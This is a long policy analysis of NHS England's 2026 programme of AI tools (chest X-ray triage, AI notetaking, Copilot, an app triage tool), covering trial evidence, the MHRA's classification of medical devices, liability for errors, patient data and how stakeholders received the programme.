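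Equipment can go underused when organisations buy it and change little else, as virtual wards show. These wards, which let patients stay at home while hospital staff monitor them remotely, exist all over England, but Mistry said that use varies by a factor of two or three between regions. He attributed this to how far local services had changed the way they work.

Staff need time as well as training. A digital lead interviewed by The King's Fund said that clinicians can't run improvement projects on top of their expected patient care. According to Mistry, "pet projects" that lead nowhere also leave staff tired of change, so a hospital that has run five pilots may find it harder to introduce a sixth tool.

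The leaked March plan's even split between buying systems and changing how people work is a step towards both rules of thumb, but still falls well short of either.

### Tools that don't connect

Technologies that work on their own tend to spread fastest in the NHS. Mistry's examples include the text messaging service Accurx, which many GP practices use to contact patients. Copilot has a similar advantage, since it runs inside Microsoft programs that NHS staff already have.

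A clinical AI tool usually has to take information from other systems and return its results to them. Mistry said some district nurses use three electronic record systems and copy notes between them by hand. An AI tool that needs a fourth login would make their day longer.

Besides the difficulty of connecting the software, the same tool can perform differently in another hospital. Pathology laboratories, for example, stain and scan tissue differently, which changes the images the AI interprets. The King's Fund also describes two sites that chose different settings for the same kind of tool. One limited false alarms to the number its radiologists had time to check, and the other accepted more. The two sites would report different results, and a third hospital could not tell from either what to expect.

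NHS England's preference for notetaking inside the patient record should help mainly the trusts whose systems are already modern and well connected.

### The AI Diagnostic Fund

NHS England's main attempt to avoid these problems began in July 2023 with the £21m AI Diagnostic Fund, which paid for AI tools that analyse chest scans, nearly all of them X-rays. The software looks for possible signs of cancer and other conditions, and in most places it also moves urgent cases up the queue, but a trained clinician still reads every image.

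The fund went to 12 imaging networks, groups of neighbouring trusts that already worked together. Each network chose one tool for all its members. Trusts that were further ahead shared their paperwork with the rest. A senior official in NHS England was responsible for the whole programme.

By July 2026 the tools were in use at 64 trusts and had helped review 3.2 million chest X-rays, according to KPMG's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026). They are now used for about a third of the chest X-rays taken in England. The average time to report an abnormal X-ray had fallen from about eight days to four.

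Rob Dale, who leads the programme at NHS England, gave these figures on a podcast that the consultancy KPMG co-produces. KPMG also wrote the article. The figures are before-and-after comparisons with no control group.

Across all chest X-rays, the time fell by only one day, from five to four. The two results are consistent if about a quarter of X-rays are abnormal. In that case, faster reporting of abnormal X-rays would explain the whole improvement, and patients with normal X-rays would have waited as long as before. Prioritising abnormal X-rays would still be sensible, because patients who may be ill get their results sooner.

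The independent evaluation by Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, covers the difficult early period in ten of the 12 networks. They carried out 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. The table combines their dates with Dale's figure for 2026.

| Stage | Expected | What happened |
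|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed | November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks studied most closely |
| First use with patients | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| 24 trusts using AI | Not stated | November 2024 |
| 43 trusts using AI | Not stated | June 2025 |
| 64 trusts using AI | Not stated | By July 2026 |

Trusts that bought AI as a group still had to do the local work. The networks had no power to sign contracts for their members, so some asked one trust to lead and others left every trust to sign its own. Losing suppliers disputed the decisions, sometimes with legal challenges. Each trust had its own safety and data forms, and many would not accept anyone else's. Trusts also stored their scans in different systems, so engineers often had to connect the AI again at every trust. Sixteen suppliers had bid but only two had won, so much of this effort went into repeatedly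 approving and installing the same two companies' products.

Dedicated project managers clearly helped. In trusts without them, clinical staff arranged the meetings and chased the approvals on top of their usual jobs. One network had already moved its trusts onto the same IT systems, so it avoided much of the repetition.

The evaluation may understate the problems, because one of the two missing networks was having too much difficulty with its AI to take part. The delays also prevented Ramsay and colleagues from studying the effect on patients. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* sets out the plan for a second phase intended to study that effect.

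Dale advised the rest of government to decide how to measure success before starting, and he said his programme had done so. NHS England did require trusts to supply "before" figures to get the money. But seven of the ten networks had trouble producing the data quickly, often because it was held in systems that didn't link up. The "before" figures may therefore be less reliable than the "after" figures.

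Unlike most pilots, the fund still spread its tool widely, reaching 64 trusts in three years, including many that would never have bought it alone. Notetaking could take even longer to spread because it involves far more staff than reading X-rays does.

### Faster reports without faster diagnoses

A quicker X-ray report is useful mainly if it speeds up the next steps. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues tested this in LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of 93,326 chest X-rays that GPs had requested at five English trusts (*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, 2026). The AI moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue on randomly chosen days and left the order alone on the others.

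| Median time from X-ray | AI sorts the queue | AI doesn't sort the queue |
|---|---|---|
| To the radiology report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Woznitza explained in NIHR UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* that the delay comes after the report, such as in the wait for a scan or a clinic appointment. NHS guidance says that a patient with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours. In the whole trial, 477 patients had a scan that soon. Woznitza and colleagues concluded that the NHS should leave out queue-sorting when it installs AI for X-rays requested by GPs. Eight of the ten networks in the evaluation had chosen tools that sort the queue.

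The trial doesn't show that the fund was a waste of money. The trial hospitals were already reporting X-rays in about two days, so the AI could save only 13 hours. Saving four days might matter more. The AI was also on in both halves of the trial, so the comparison doesn't measure its value as a check on the radiologist. That value may be considerable, because in 53 of the 558 patients with lung cancer the AI flagged an X-ray that the radiologist had reported as normal. Half of those patients waited more than 106 days for a diagnosis. But the AI's reading differed from the radiologist's on 30% of all X-rays, and in about three-quarters of those cases nothing turned out to need action.

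An earlier study by some of the same researchers had a better result without AI. Radiographers read each X-ray while the patient was still in the department and sent anyone with a worrying X-ray for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Changing what happens after the X-ray seems to help patients more than reading it sooner.

### £20m to reach every trust

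In June 2026, three months after the trial results came out, ministers announced £20m to put AI chest X-ray tools into every trust in England by 2029. About half of trusts already had them. In the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, ministers called the technology "proven" and expected it to help more patients start treatment within 62 days of a GP referral. They relied on the fall from eight days to four, which they described as early data. They did not mention the trial, in which patients did not start treatment any sooner.

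They also said that the tools had given more than four million patients a faster diagnosis or all-clear. KPMG's article a month later put the number of X-rays at 3.2 million, although Dale may have been using older figures. The four million figure includes every patient whose X-ray went through the software, whether or not it helped them.

The original £21m came to about £320,000 for each of 66 trusts. If all of the new money went to the other 58 hospital trusts, they would get about £345,000 each. Existing users will also need to renew their licences, and the UK government did not say who would pay.

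Michelle Mitchell, chief executive of Cancer Research UK, welcomed the move beyond individual pilots but said AI would speed up diagnosis only with enough staff and well-designed services. The same announcement included £8.1m to test six more technologies at 13 sites, with a promise to roll out any that prove effective.

This is almost the reverse of pilotitis. NHS England spread an AI tool and ministers are extending it, although the best trial so far suggests that one of its main functions doesn't get patients diagnosed any sooner.

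### Fewer pilots or better ones?

Everyone in this debate thinks the NHS runs too many pilots, but they disagree on what to do about it. Sridharan and Balsdon want trusts to accept the existing evidence and start using the tools, because each repeated trial of a good tool delays its benefits and takes up staff who could be helping colleagues to use it.

Mistry and Bridgewater put more weight on how pilots are chosen and run. Mistry described an NHS organisation that now runs fewer pilots and adopts more of what it tests. Before a pilot starts, its staff agree which problems matter most, decide what result would count as success, and make sure there is money to continue if they get it. Bridgewater has banned the word "pilot" in his organisation and talks about "proof of value", meaning a test good enough that nobody needs to repeat it. Checkland wants the NHS to wait for results, and The BMJ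 has argued for stricter standards of evidence.

Whether a pilot is worth repeating depends largely on whether a result from one hospital holds in another. If notetaking saves as much time in Cornwall as it did in London, another pilot in Cornwall is a waste. Trusts use different products and record systems, which is reason to doubt that it will. But the usual local pilot can't settle the question, because it has only a few dozen volunteers and no comparison group. Sridharan is right to want an end to such pilots for that reason.

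A trust could instead introduce the tool permanently, one clinic at a time in random order, and compare the clinics using it with those still waiting. That also seems a fair answer to Balsdon's question about when a pilot becomes replication, because the trust would be piloting and replicating the tool at the same time.

It would have to be willing to stop if the results were poor, which the NHS finds hard. Fuller told the Health and Social Care Committee that it is much easier to start things than to end them, partly because clinicians care so much about their projects. Her one example of a recent failure was a scheme to find people with high blood pressure in places such as dental surgeries, which proved worse value than other ways of finding them. McLean said that pilots without support tend to "fizzle out". A national programme with a budget and a deadline is less likely to end that way,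 and in July NHS England did not say what results would make it slow down or stop.

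## Who checks that the tools are safe, and who answers for errors?

NHS England can stop an AI tool. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), an agency of the health department, can also take an unsafe tool off the market, but only if it legally counts as a medical device. Much of the software in the July 2026 rollout doesn't.

| Rules | Who has to follow them | AI triage | AI notetaking | Copilot |
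|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device rules | The maker | Almost certainly apply | Apply only if the tool does more than record, summarise and draft | Probably don't apply |
| NHS clinical safety standards | The maker and the NHS organisation | Apply | Apply | Unclear, but should apply when staff use it in patient care |
| Data protection law | The NHS organisation and the supplier | Applies | Applies | Applies |

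Two other bodies play a smaller part. NICE assesses some technologies, but trusts and practices can buy software without waiting for its assessment. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects health services, not the software they use. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, CQC inspectors may check whether staff have been trained on a new tool and know how to report problems with it.

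### When software counts as a medical device

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The regulator, the MHRA, judges that intention from the maker's instructions, labels and advertising, according to its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on 29 July 2026. Software doesn't become a device just because a hospital uses it or because it contains a large language model.

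The MHRA gives nine examples of notetaking tools, including these:

| What the tool does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for the clinician to check | No |
| Suggests a clinical code for a condition that someone named aloud | No |
| Drafts a discharge summary from the conversation and the patient's record, for the clinician to check | No |
| Summarises a consultation, but the maker claims that it "guides diagnosis" | Yes |
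| Offers optional "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes, even with a disclaimer |
| Saves notes without review and orders tests by itself | Yes |

Two identical products can therefore be classified differently because one company made bolder claims. This gives companies a reason to describe their products modestly, but a disclaimer doesn't help if they make medical claims elsewhere.

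The next step is to work out the device's risk class. For class I, the lowest, the maker declares that its product meets the rules and registers it with the MHRA. From class IIa upwards, an independent "approved body" must certify the product. Diagnostic software belongs in class IIa if it gives a diagnosis by itself or supplies decisive information for making one. The MHRA's example is a tool that calculates how likely a patient is to have a disease, if clinicians are meant to rely on the result to choose treatment.

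A triage tool is almost certainly a medical device, because NHS England's guidance lists triage among the functions that make software one. Its class is less certain. The MHRA's *Appendix 1 symptom checkers* puts symptom checkers in class I unless they allow direct diagnosis. Visiba Triage, probably the product in the Sussex trial, gives clinicians a list of possible diagnoses with probabilities, which points towards class IIa. A version that showed only an urgency rating might stay in class I. NHS England did not name its supplier in July, so outsiders can't look up the tool's class. The class matters because the device rules would let a class I tool sort millions of patients without any independent check of the maker's evidence.

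The MHRA's July guidance doesn't mention Copilot. Its closest example is software that summarises a meeting between clinical experts, which isn't a medical device even if the summary helps them decide on treatment. Microsoft sells Copilot for office work, and NHS England forbids staff to use it for diagnosis. If a doctor broke that ban and asked Copilot to interpret a blood test, that wouldn't make it a medical device, because misuse alone doesn't change what the maker intended.

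Copilot could still end up being used clinically. NHS England points out that AI add-ons to ordinary office software can act as notetaking tools. A clinician who has Copilot summarise a video consultation in Teams is using it as one, perhaps without any of the checks a trust would make before buying a notetaking tool.

### The rule that changed in July

Until 29 July, NHS England told trusts that a notetaking tool using generative AI to write summaries "likely would qualify as a medical device". Its supplier registry required tools to be registered as at least class I devices. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, from an MHRA testing programme, describes TORTUS, the tool in the Great Ormond Street evaluation, as a self-declared class I device. On 29 July, the MHRA announced that tools intended only to summarise were not medical devices, and NHS England updated its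 guidance the same day.

MHRA chief executive Lawrence Tallon said in Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology* that the guidance was meant to remove ambiguity and help the NHS adopt lower-risk tools faster. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reported that some doctors and patient advocates were dismayed, and objected that clinicians would have to judge the accuracy of products they had no training to assess.

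In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians argued that a summarising tool does more than take notes, because it determines which facts are important enough to keep. If it leaves out something relevant, the next doctor may make a worse decision. The college also expected more of the blame for errors to fall on clinicians and trusts.

The college is right that summarising involves judgement, as the missing negative findings at Great Ormond Street showed. But class I registration would not have caught such omissions before the tool went on sale, because makers certify class I products themselves. The more serious problem with treating summarising tools as ordinary software is that the device rules don't then require their makers to keep monitoring them once they are in use. Trusts will have to write monitoring into their contracts and do more of it themselves.

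The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to NHS patients, has opened an investigation into notetaking tools in hospitals, according to its *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026).

### What NHS organisations have to check

NHS England's clinical safety standards apply whether or not a product is a medical device. The maker follows DCB0129, and the organisation that installs the product follows DCB0160. Under DCB0160, a trust appoints a clinical safety officer and keeps a hazard log of what could go wrong. For a notetaking tool, one entry might be that the draft note leaves out a drug allergy. The trust would record how likely that is, how badly it could hurt a patient and how it will reduce the risk, such as by making clinicians confirm allergies separately. It then explains in a safety case why the remaining risk is acceptable.

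Safety checks are useful, but they depend on people who have the time and knowledge to do them. NHS England told trusts to work out for themselves whether a product is a medical device instead of accepting the supplier's word. A large teaching hospital can probably do this, but a small GP practice will struggle. NHS England advises practices to ask their integrated care board for help, but the boards are cutting their running costs.

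NHS England's guidance allowed organisations to trial notetaking tools for up to four months, but the trials were not exempt from the rules and could not be used to get around them.

On the day of the MHRA's ruling, Tallon and Rob Thompson of NHS England wrote to the leaders of trusts and integrated care boards. Their letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), makes users responsible for checking anything the AI writes before they rely on it. Boards should make sure staff know the tools make mistakes, and that someone reviews each update in case it turns the product into a medical device. Contracts should let the trust monitor performance when the supplier changes the underlying AI model.

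A software update can add functions that the original safety check didn't cover. A trust could buy a tool that only summarises and find a year later that it suggests treatments. Thompson and Tallon expect notetaking tools to move on to ordering medicines and tests.

The letter is less strict about separate notetaking tools than Thompson's earlier comments suggested. It tells organisations to buy products that connect to the patient record "either natively or through full integration", so a separate product is still acceptable if it is fully integrated.

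### If the triage tool sends a heart attack to the pharmacy

Suppose a 56-year-old man uses the triage tool because he feels sick and his chest has been burning since breakfast. He thinks he has indigestion, but he is having a heart attack. The tool rates him as low urgency and suggests a pharmacy. A GP reads the summary, as clinicians did in the Sussex trial, according to HTN. The GP agrees with the tool, and the pharmacist sells the man an antacid. He collapses that night and survives with a damaged heart.

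To win compensation for negligence, he would have to show that someone who owed him a duty of care fell below a reasonable standard, and that earlier treatment would have prevented some of the damage.

**The practice** is the most likely to be sued. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, considers it "far more likely" that patients will sue the organisation treating them than the company that made the AI. The practice probably can't avoid liability by blaming its supplier. NHS England's notetaking guidance warns that a trust or practice may have a "non-delegable" duty, meaning that it remains responsible for a patient's care even when it gives part of the work to someone else. *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co's analysis of a July statement by legal experts, concludes that this duty will apply to trusts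 using AI.

A state scheme would pay any compensation. NHS Resolution's *Clinical Negligence Scheme for General Practice frequently asked questions* confirms that the scheme covers GPs and their staff when they triage online requests. Practices don't pay to belong to it.

**The GP** would be judged by the usual tests, named after two court cases, Bolam and Bolitho. Under Bolam, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. Under Bolitho, a court can reject those doctors' opinion if it is illogical. Many GPs would have phoned the man at once if the summary mentioned a burning chest and nausea, so the GP would have a much better defence if the software had left out the chest symptoms.

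No court has yet settled how far a doctor may rely on AI. NHS Resolution expects lawyers to ask whether the doctor used any judgement of their own, followed the training and took account of the tool's known weaknesses. A GP might also face a disciplinary case, which the state scheme doesn't cover.

**The supplier** might be liable if the software was defective. But NHS Resolution warns that product liability law may not cover harm that takes years to appear. That could matter for a missed cancer, though not for a heart attack the same night. It is also hard to define a defect in a tool that is known to make mistakes. If the supplier promised 95% accuracy and delivered it, the tool may not count as defective even though it was wrong in the man's case.

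The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is reviewing how product liability law applies to digital products and AI. Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims, said a public consultation was due in the second half of 2026.

The NHS could also try to recover the money from the supplier under its contract. NHS Resolution tells organisations to make sure suppliers have enough insurance to cover this. But NHS England is providing the triage tool nationally, so a practice may have no contract with the supplier and would then depend on the terms NHS England negotiated.

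**NHS England** chose the tool and is putting it in the NHS App. If it also decides how cautious the software should be, the man could argue that it set the threshold carelessly. NHS England would probably reply that the practice was responsible for his treatment, and it is unclear who would win. Once NHS England is abolished, any claims against it would presumably pass to the health department.

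**The pharmacy** could share the blame if the man mentioned his chest and the pharmacist asked no further questions. The state scheme for GPs doesn't cover community pharmacies, so the pharmacy would need its own insurance. If NHS England succeeds in sending more patients to pharmacies, the pharmacies will take on some of the legal risk.

The man would be least likely to win compensation if everyone had behaved reasonably. If the summary looked harmless, the GP read it carefully and the practice followed every safety standard, he might be unable to prove negligence by anyone in the NHS. He would then have to rely on product liability law, which is uncertain, and could end up with no compensation.

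The case would change again if no clinician had read his request. With no GP's decision to test, the question would be whether it was reasonable to let software decide. Data protection law also gives people extra rights over significant decisions made entirely by computer. NHS Resolution regards AI as a support for clinical judgement, not a substitute, "unless explicitly authorised otherwise", but doesn't say who could authorise it. NHS England would need to settle this before letting the tool send patients to pharmacies by itself.

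### Recordings and patient data

Clinicians can rely on a patient's implied consent, rather than explicit consent, to use a notetaking tool, just as a GP does when sharing a patient's details with a hospital for a referral. But because the tools are new, the clinician must tell the patient about the tool at the start of the appointment, according to NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, which the data protection regulator reviewed. If the patient refuses, the clinician must take notes another way.

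Patients may refuse less often in ordinary clinics than in the Great Ormond Street study, which asked for written consent, because they now have to speak up to stop the tool being used. Fewer refusals wouldn't necessarily mean that patients were happier about it. NHS England also expects that clinicians may eventually not need to tell patients who are already familiar with the tools each time they use one.

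A patient who changes their mind halfway through can stop the recording. They can't undo what has already been recorded, but they can object to the organisation keeping it. If a patient lacks the capacity to decide, the clinician has to check for an earlier objection or for someone with legal authority to decide for them. If there is neither, the clinician acts in the patient's best interests.

Recordings may be stored on the supplier's computers or the trust's own. NHS England doesn't prescribe one location, but organisations have to find out where the audio, transcript and draft are at each stage. Once the clinician has approved the note, the organisation can delete the recording and transcript, or keep them longer to check the tool's accuracy. Patients can ask for copies while these files exist, and a request pauses any deletion.

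Deleting recordings quickly protects patients' privacy, but it also removes the evidence of what was said. If a patient later says she mentioned chest pain and the note doesn't include it, there is no recording to check. NHS Resolution advises organisations to document which version of a tool they were using and how clinicians used its output, but neither would show what the patient said. A trust could keep a small random sample of recordings for a few months, with proper safeguards, to measure the tool's errors, though this would rarely help an individual patient with a claim.

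Suppliers may handle patient data only for purposes that the NHS organisation sets. Legally, the trust or practice should be the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the supplier a "processor", which follows instructions. A supplier that makes some of those decisions may become a joint controller, with its own legal responsibilities. NHS England tells organisations to ensure suppliers don't use patient data for anything beyond the patient's care. Training new AI products has separate requirements, so a trust should look closely at any contract that lets a supplier use recordings to "improve" its service.

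An organisation will almost certainly have to complete a data protection impact assessment before it starts using an AI tool. This is a written analysis of the risks to people's privacy and how to reduce them. NHS England provides a template.

### The National Commission

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on new rules. A hospital doctor and a GP led it. The commission asked for evidence between December 2025 and February 2026 and got 761 responses, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Of the respondents, 73% disagreed that the current framework is enough to ensure safety and performance.

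This was an open call for evidence, so respondents chose to take part, and many probably had a professional interest or a grievance. The figure is good evidence that people who follow the subject closely are dissatisfied, but it can't show what the public or most NHS staff think.

The Commission published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). It found that the existing rules suit products that stay much the same after they go on sale, whereas AI tools change often and perform differently from one hospital to another. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes the main proposals:

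- The MHRA should look again at class I, because many AI products are in it on the maker's word alone and some may need more scrutiny.
- A new product could start in a few well-prepared hospitals and get full authorisation after it had produced evidence there.
- Makers should report more regularly on how their products perform, and face fines if they break the law.
- Contracts should state which risks the maker handles and which the hospital handles, so that frontline staff don't carry them all.
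- The health department should bring organisations together to make sure that patients can get redress when their care falls short.

The first proposal could reopen July's decision on notetaking tools, because the Commission also wants a clearer definition of a medical device. Six weeks before the Commission published any recommendations, Thompson and Tallon had written that the July guidance reflected its recommendation for a proportionate approach.

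The proposal on redress is the weakest because it recommends bringing organisations together, which would leave unclear who should pay the man with the heart attack. Members of the National AI Commission had agreed at an earlier meeting that unclear liability was a "significant blocker" to using AI in healthcare, according to the minutes.

On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations and set out first steps for each in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that the MHRA also opened applications for a new round of its AI Airlock, a programme for testing how to regulate AI devices. This round will cover how to monitor products after they go on sale.

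A new definition of a medical device would need new regulations, which take longer than accepting a recommendation. The triage tool's national deadline is April 2028, 18 months after the government's response. If the regulations aren't ready by then, the tool will be introduced nationwide under the current rules.

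## How was the announcement received?

Most organisations that responded in July 2026 welcomed the money but doubted how much time the AI tools would save. The country was about to change prime minister, and the Royal College of Nursing addressed its response partly to "the incoming government".

Press coverage was mixed. The news agency PA Media based its story, *AI triage tool cuts GP phone queue by nearly a third* (Newton, 2026), on NHS England's own figure from one practice. The Guardian had given more space to doubts two days earlier. According to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2026), health leaders told the newspaper they were worried about patient privacy, people who are less confident with technology, and the limited evidence on productivity. Pulse opened its report by saying the Sussex trial had "reduced demand on GP services", but noted further down that NHS England had not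 said whether the practice's workload had fallen.

### Trust leaders, nurses and physiotherapists

The warmest comments were in NHS England's press release, from people whose organisations already used the tools. Ahmed Mahdi, an emergency consultant at St George's, said AI notetaking let staff see more patients every shift and took pressure off them. Mark Cubbon of Manchester University trust put more emphasis on safeguards and on involving clinicians in how the tools are used. NHS England chose whom to quote, however, and was unlikely to include a doctor who had stopped using the tools.

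Sir Ciarán Devane of the NHS Alliance wanted local leaders to have as much discretion as possible over what they buy, Healthcare Management reported. He also warned that the NHS had raided capital budgets for savings before, according to The Next Web. His case for discretion is reasonable, since trusts have different patients and record systems. But it conflicts with the case for ending pilots, because trusts could use that discretion to keep delaying adoption.

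Lynn Woolsey, the Royal College of Nursing's chief nursing officer, wanted the NHS to fix its basic equipment first. In the college's *Patient safety must be at heart of NHS technology upgrade* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, she said some community nurses still had no mobile phone and other staff shared "painfully slow computers". The programme may not help much with this, because trusts can't use its frontline productivity money for routine replacement of old equipment. Office staff, many of whom Copilot is supposed to help, have similar trouble. In October, Healthcare Management reported an analysis of YouGov data in which 92% of NHS corporate, managerial and support staff lost time every week to IT problems.

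Woolsey also warned of "overly-optimistic assessments" of AI's productivity benefits and of time lost correcting flawed work. She asked for a guarantee that a health professional would make the decisions at key points in AI triage. Her wording would still allow software to handle the simpler steps alone. In the spring, Clow and Hope had promised clinical review, but the July press release contained no such guarantee.

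The Chartered Society of Physiotherapy responded on 8 July 2026. Euan McComiskie, its health informatics lead, found the investment encouraging but was concerned that some members and their employers lacked the confidence, skills or systems to use the tools. The society offers an online course in digital and data skills, which is also open to other allied health professionals.

### Doctors' bodies

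The BMA does not appear to have commented on the 4 July announcement. Four days later it responded to the government's capital plan, which includes the technology money, but its response, *Big questions remain over how far NHS capital spending plans will stretch* (2026), opens with old, cramped and overheated buildings.

The BMA had already attacked the government's wider plans for AI in May, when it published *NHS workforce plan appears to be a "massive, dangerous gamble" on AI* (2026) after the Financial Times reported on a draft of the plan. Dr Amit Kochhar, the union's workforce lead, accused the government of accepting a shortage of doctors as a fact of life. Other health unions and professional bodies shared the concern. The Royal College of Nursing attached to its July statement a joint call to pause the workforce plan, partly on the grounds that it relied too much on AI. Staff who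 expect ministers to use AI to justify hiring fewer people have reason to be wary of a notetaking tool, even if they would enjoy using it.

The Single Patient Record had also drawn criticism before July. In May 2026 Dr Katie Bramall, who chairs the BMA's GP committee, said GPs in England had taken no part in discussions about who would see the record, what they could use it for or which company would run it. She asked why the NHS needed another system when hospital staff could already view the live GP record. One answer is that the GP record doesn't show everything that other hospitals have done. Questions about access and control are harder to answer because ministers plan to settle much of that later through regulations.

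The Royal College of GPs' (RCGP) view of the July announcement is unclear. Its press log (RCGP, 2026) has an entry for 10 July headed "AI triage", but the text underneath is about proposed inspections of GP practices. In June the college was concerned that new hospital features in the NHS App would add to GPs' work. A year earlier it had been fairly positive about the app. In *NHS App has a lot of potential* (RCGP, 2025), Professor Kamila Hawthorne, then the college's chair, said GPs were often early adopters of technology, though the college wanted the app's expansion to be "practical and achievable".

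### Patients, think tanks and suppliers

Comments from patient groups are hard to find in the coverage. Digital Health's *Health sector cautiously welcomes NHS AI rollout* quoted seven people, none of them from a patient group or a political party. Opposition parties may well have commented elsewhere. Surveys give more evidence of patients' views. The Health Foundation found that about half of respondents would use the triage tool. Digital Health reported that more than half of patients in the latest GP Patient Survey said it was easy to contact their practice through the existing app.

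Pritesh Mistry was concerned about patients who don't use the app. The NHS has responded to similar criticism before, saying in Digital Health's *NHS digital plans risk worsening health inequalities, say academics* that it had appointed more than 2,000 NHS App ambassadors and was working with over 1,400 libraries and community organisations that offer one-to-one help. About 13 million people in England don't have the app, or roughly 6,500 for each ambassador. Many won't want help, but an ambassador could reach only a small share of those who do.

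Mistry judged the announcement favourably overall. In The King's Fund's *Our response to the government's announcement of investment in NHS technology*, he said the government had provided "much-needed clarity" about how it would invest the £10bn. He thought evidence was limited on how far AI could raise productivity across the NHS, and he expected patients in areas with poor systems to benefit less. But he supported going ahead in stages and learning along the way. He particularly welcomed a decision to link the programmes to evaluation and measure benefits in real time. NHS England's press release doesn't mention that decision, so he presumably had access to fuller plans.

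The suppliers in the Digital Health article also welcomed the money, and tended to say the programme needed more of what they work on. Ryan Samuels of Eolas Medical called triage and notetaking "the visible tip" and wanted AI to keep hospitals' clinical guidance up to date. Steve Wightman of Access Health and Integrated Care agreed with NHS England that notetaking should be part of the patient record. He wanted day-to-day funding to reach mental health and community services, where teams may have to deal with 30 or 40 types of form. The suppliers have commercial reasons to say these things, but Wightman's point about funding is a good one because the notetaking rollout starts in hospitals.

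Barry Mulholland of the supplier MBI Health was more sceptical. He said saving time "doesn't automatically create productive time", because other work fills the gap unless managers redesign jobs and remove old tasks.

*From investment to impact* (2026), a guest article on the website of the trade body techUK, warned that using AI notetaking across the NHS would be very different from using it in a pilot. It also called NHS England's projection of 9,000 extra A&E appointments a day "encouraging", although that figure seems to assume that every A&E doctor works every day of the year.

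### The BMJ's case for evidence first

The BMJ, a medical journal, objected to how the government had decided to spend the money. *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence*, a summer 2026 editorial from BMJ Group, argued that the state should decide openly and on the basis of evidence when it commits this much taxpayers' money.

GMJ News' *NHS £10bn AI Investment Lacks Robust Evidence Framework, BMJ Analysis Finds* (2026) summarises the argument that digital tools face a much weaker test than medicines, and that the NHS should require rigorous trials and independent assessment before deploying them widely. In the UK, a regulator has to approve a new drug, and NICE assesses whether the NHS should pay for it. Doctors also expect randomised trials before a drug comes into wide use, and the system for medicines separates private interests from public ones.

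The comparison with medicines is largely fair, because trusts can buy notetaking software without waiting for NICE, and the main NHS evaluation of it had no control group. HTN's *£10bn in funding announced* reports that, of those who chose to answer the National Commission's call for evidence, 61% thought the current requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient and 65% wanted more monitoring of products already on sale.

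On openness, NHS England improved in August by publishing a breakdown of the £41bn, though it left out the costs.

The best reply to The BMJ is that software, unlike a drug, can change during a trial. A company may update its notetaking tool several times before the results arrive, so the NHS would be buying a different product from the one tested. If the tools work, every month of delay also means more typing for doctors and more patients waiting on the phone at 8am.

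In May the RCGP said it was "highly concerning" that one in seven patients were reportedly using AI chatbots instead of seeing their GP. A patient who can't get through to the surgery may ask a chatbot, and no clinician will see the answer. An NHS tool that passes a summary to a GP could well be safer, even if it is imperfect.

Trials of software can be quick, which weakens the argument about speed. The randomised trial of notetaking tools at UCLA took two months. If results do go out of date so fast, that also weakens the case for the rollout, which relies heavily on tests of a 2024-25 version of one product.

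A better argument is that delay would postpone any benefits, but its strength depends on how likely the tool is to work and how much harm it could do. A hospital can switch off a disappointing notetaking tool, and the main risk with Copilot is wasted money, so testing either as thoroughly as a new drug would probably be excessive. The triage tool is closer to a medicine, because a wrong rating could delay treatment for a heart attack, and NHS England plans to offer it to everyone who has the app. The BMJ's argument is therefore much stronger for triage than for the other two tools. NHS England could answer much of it by running a proper trial in London.

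### The missing AI strategy

Tim Horton of the Health Foundation supported much of the programme. He told Digital Health that its funding reflected the scale the foundation had said was needed. His assessment was generous, since the analysis the foundation commissioned had called for more money a year, though that sum included social care. He also approved of spending more on helping organisations use technology and less on buying it.

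He objected that the government had no long-term strategy for AI across the health service, which he called "the missing piece". Important questions remained about safeguards and how to help more organisations benefit. He warned that without a strategy, the NHS would adopt AI piecemeal and struggle to get the benefits at scale.

The Health Foundation had argued for an AI strategy before. It spoke to more than 50 senior people in the NHS, universities and industry, who broadly agreed that the lack of an overall plan was holding AI back. They also complained of poor coordination between national bodies.

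Events since July support Horton. Less than four weeks after NHS England announced the notetaking rollout, the MHRA changed the advice on which of the tools count as medical devices. The Midlands chose one notetaking supplier for the whole region, while trusts elsewhere choose their own. A good strategy might have settled the medical device question before the rollout and set out when trusts should buy together.

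A strategy could also become one more document that trusts have no money or staff to act on. The 10 Year Health Plan made many promises about AI but was published without its chapter on implementation. Trusts need decisions, such as which uses of AI always require a clinician and who pays for licences after March 2029.

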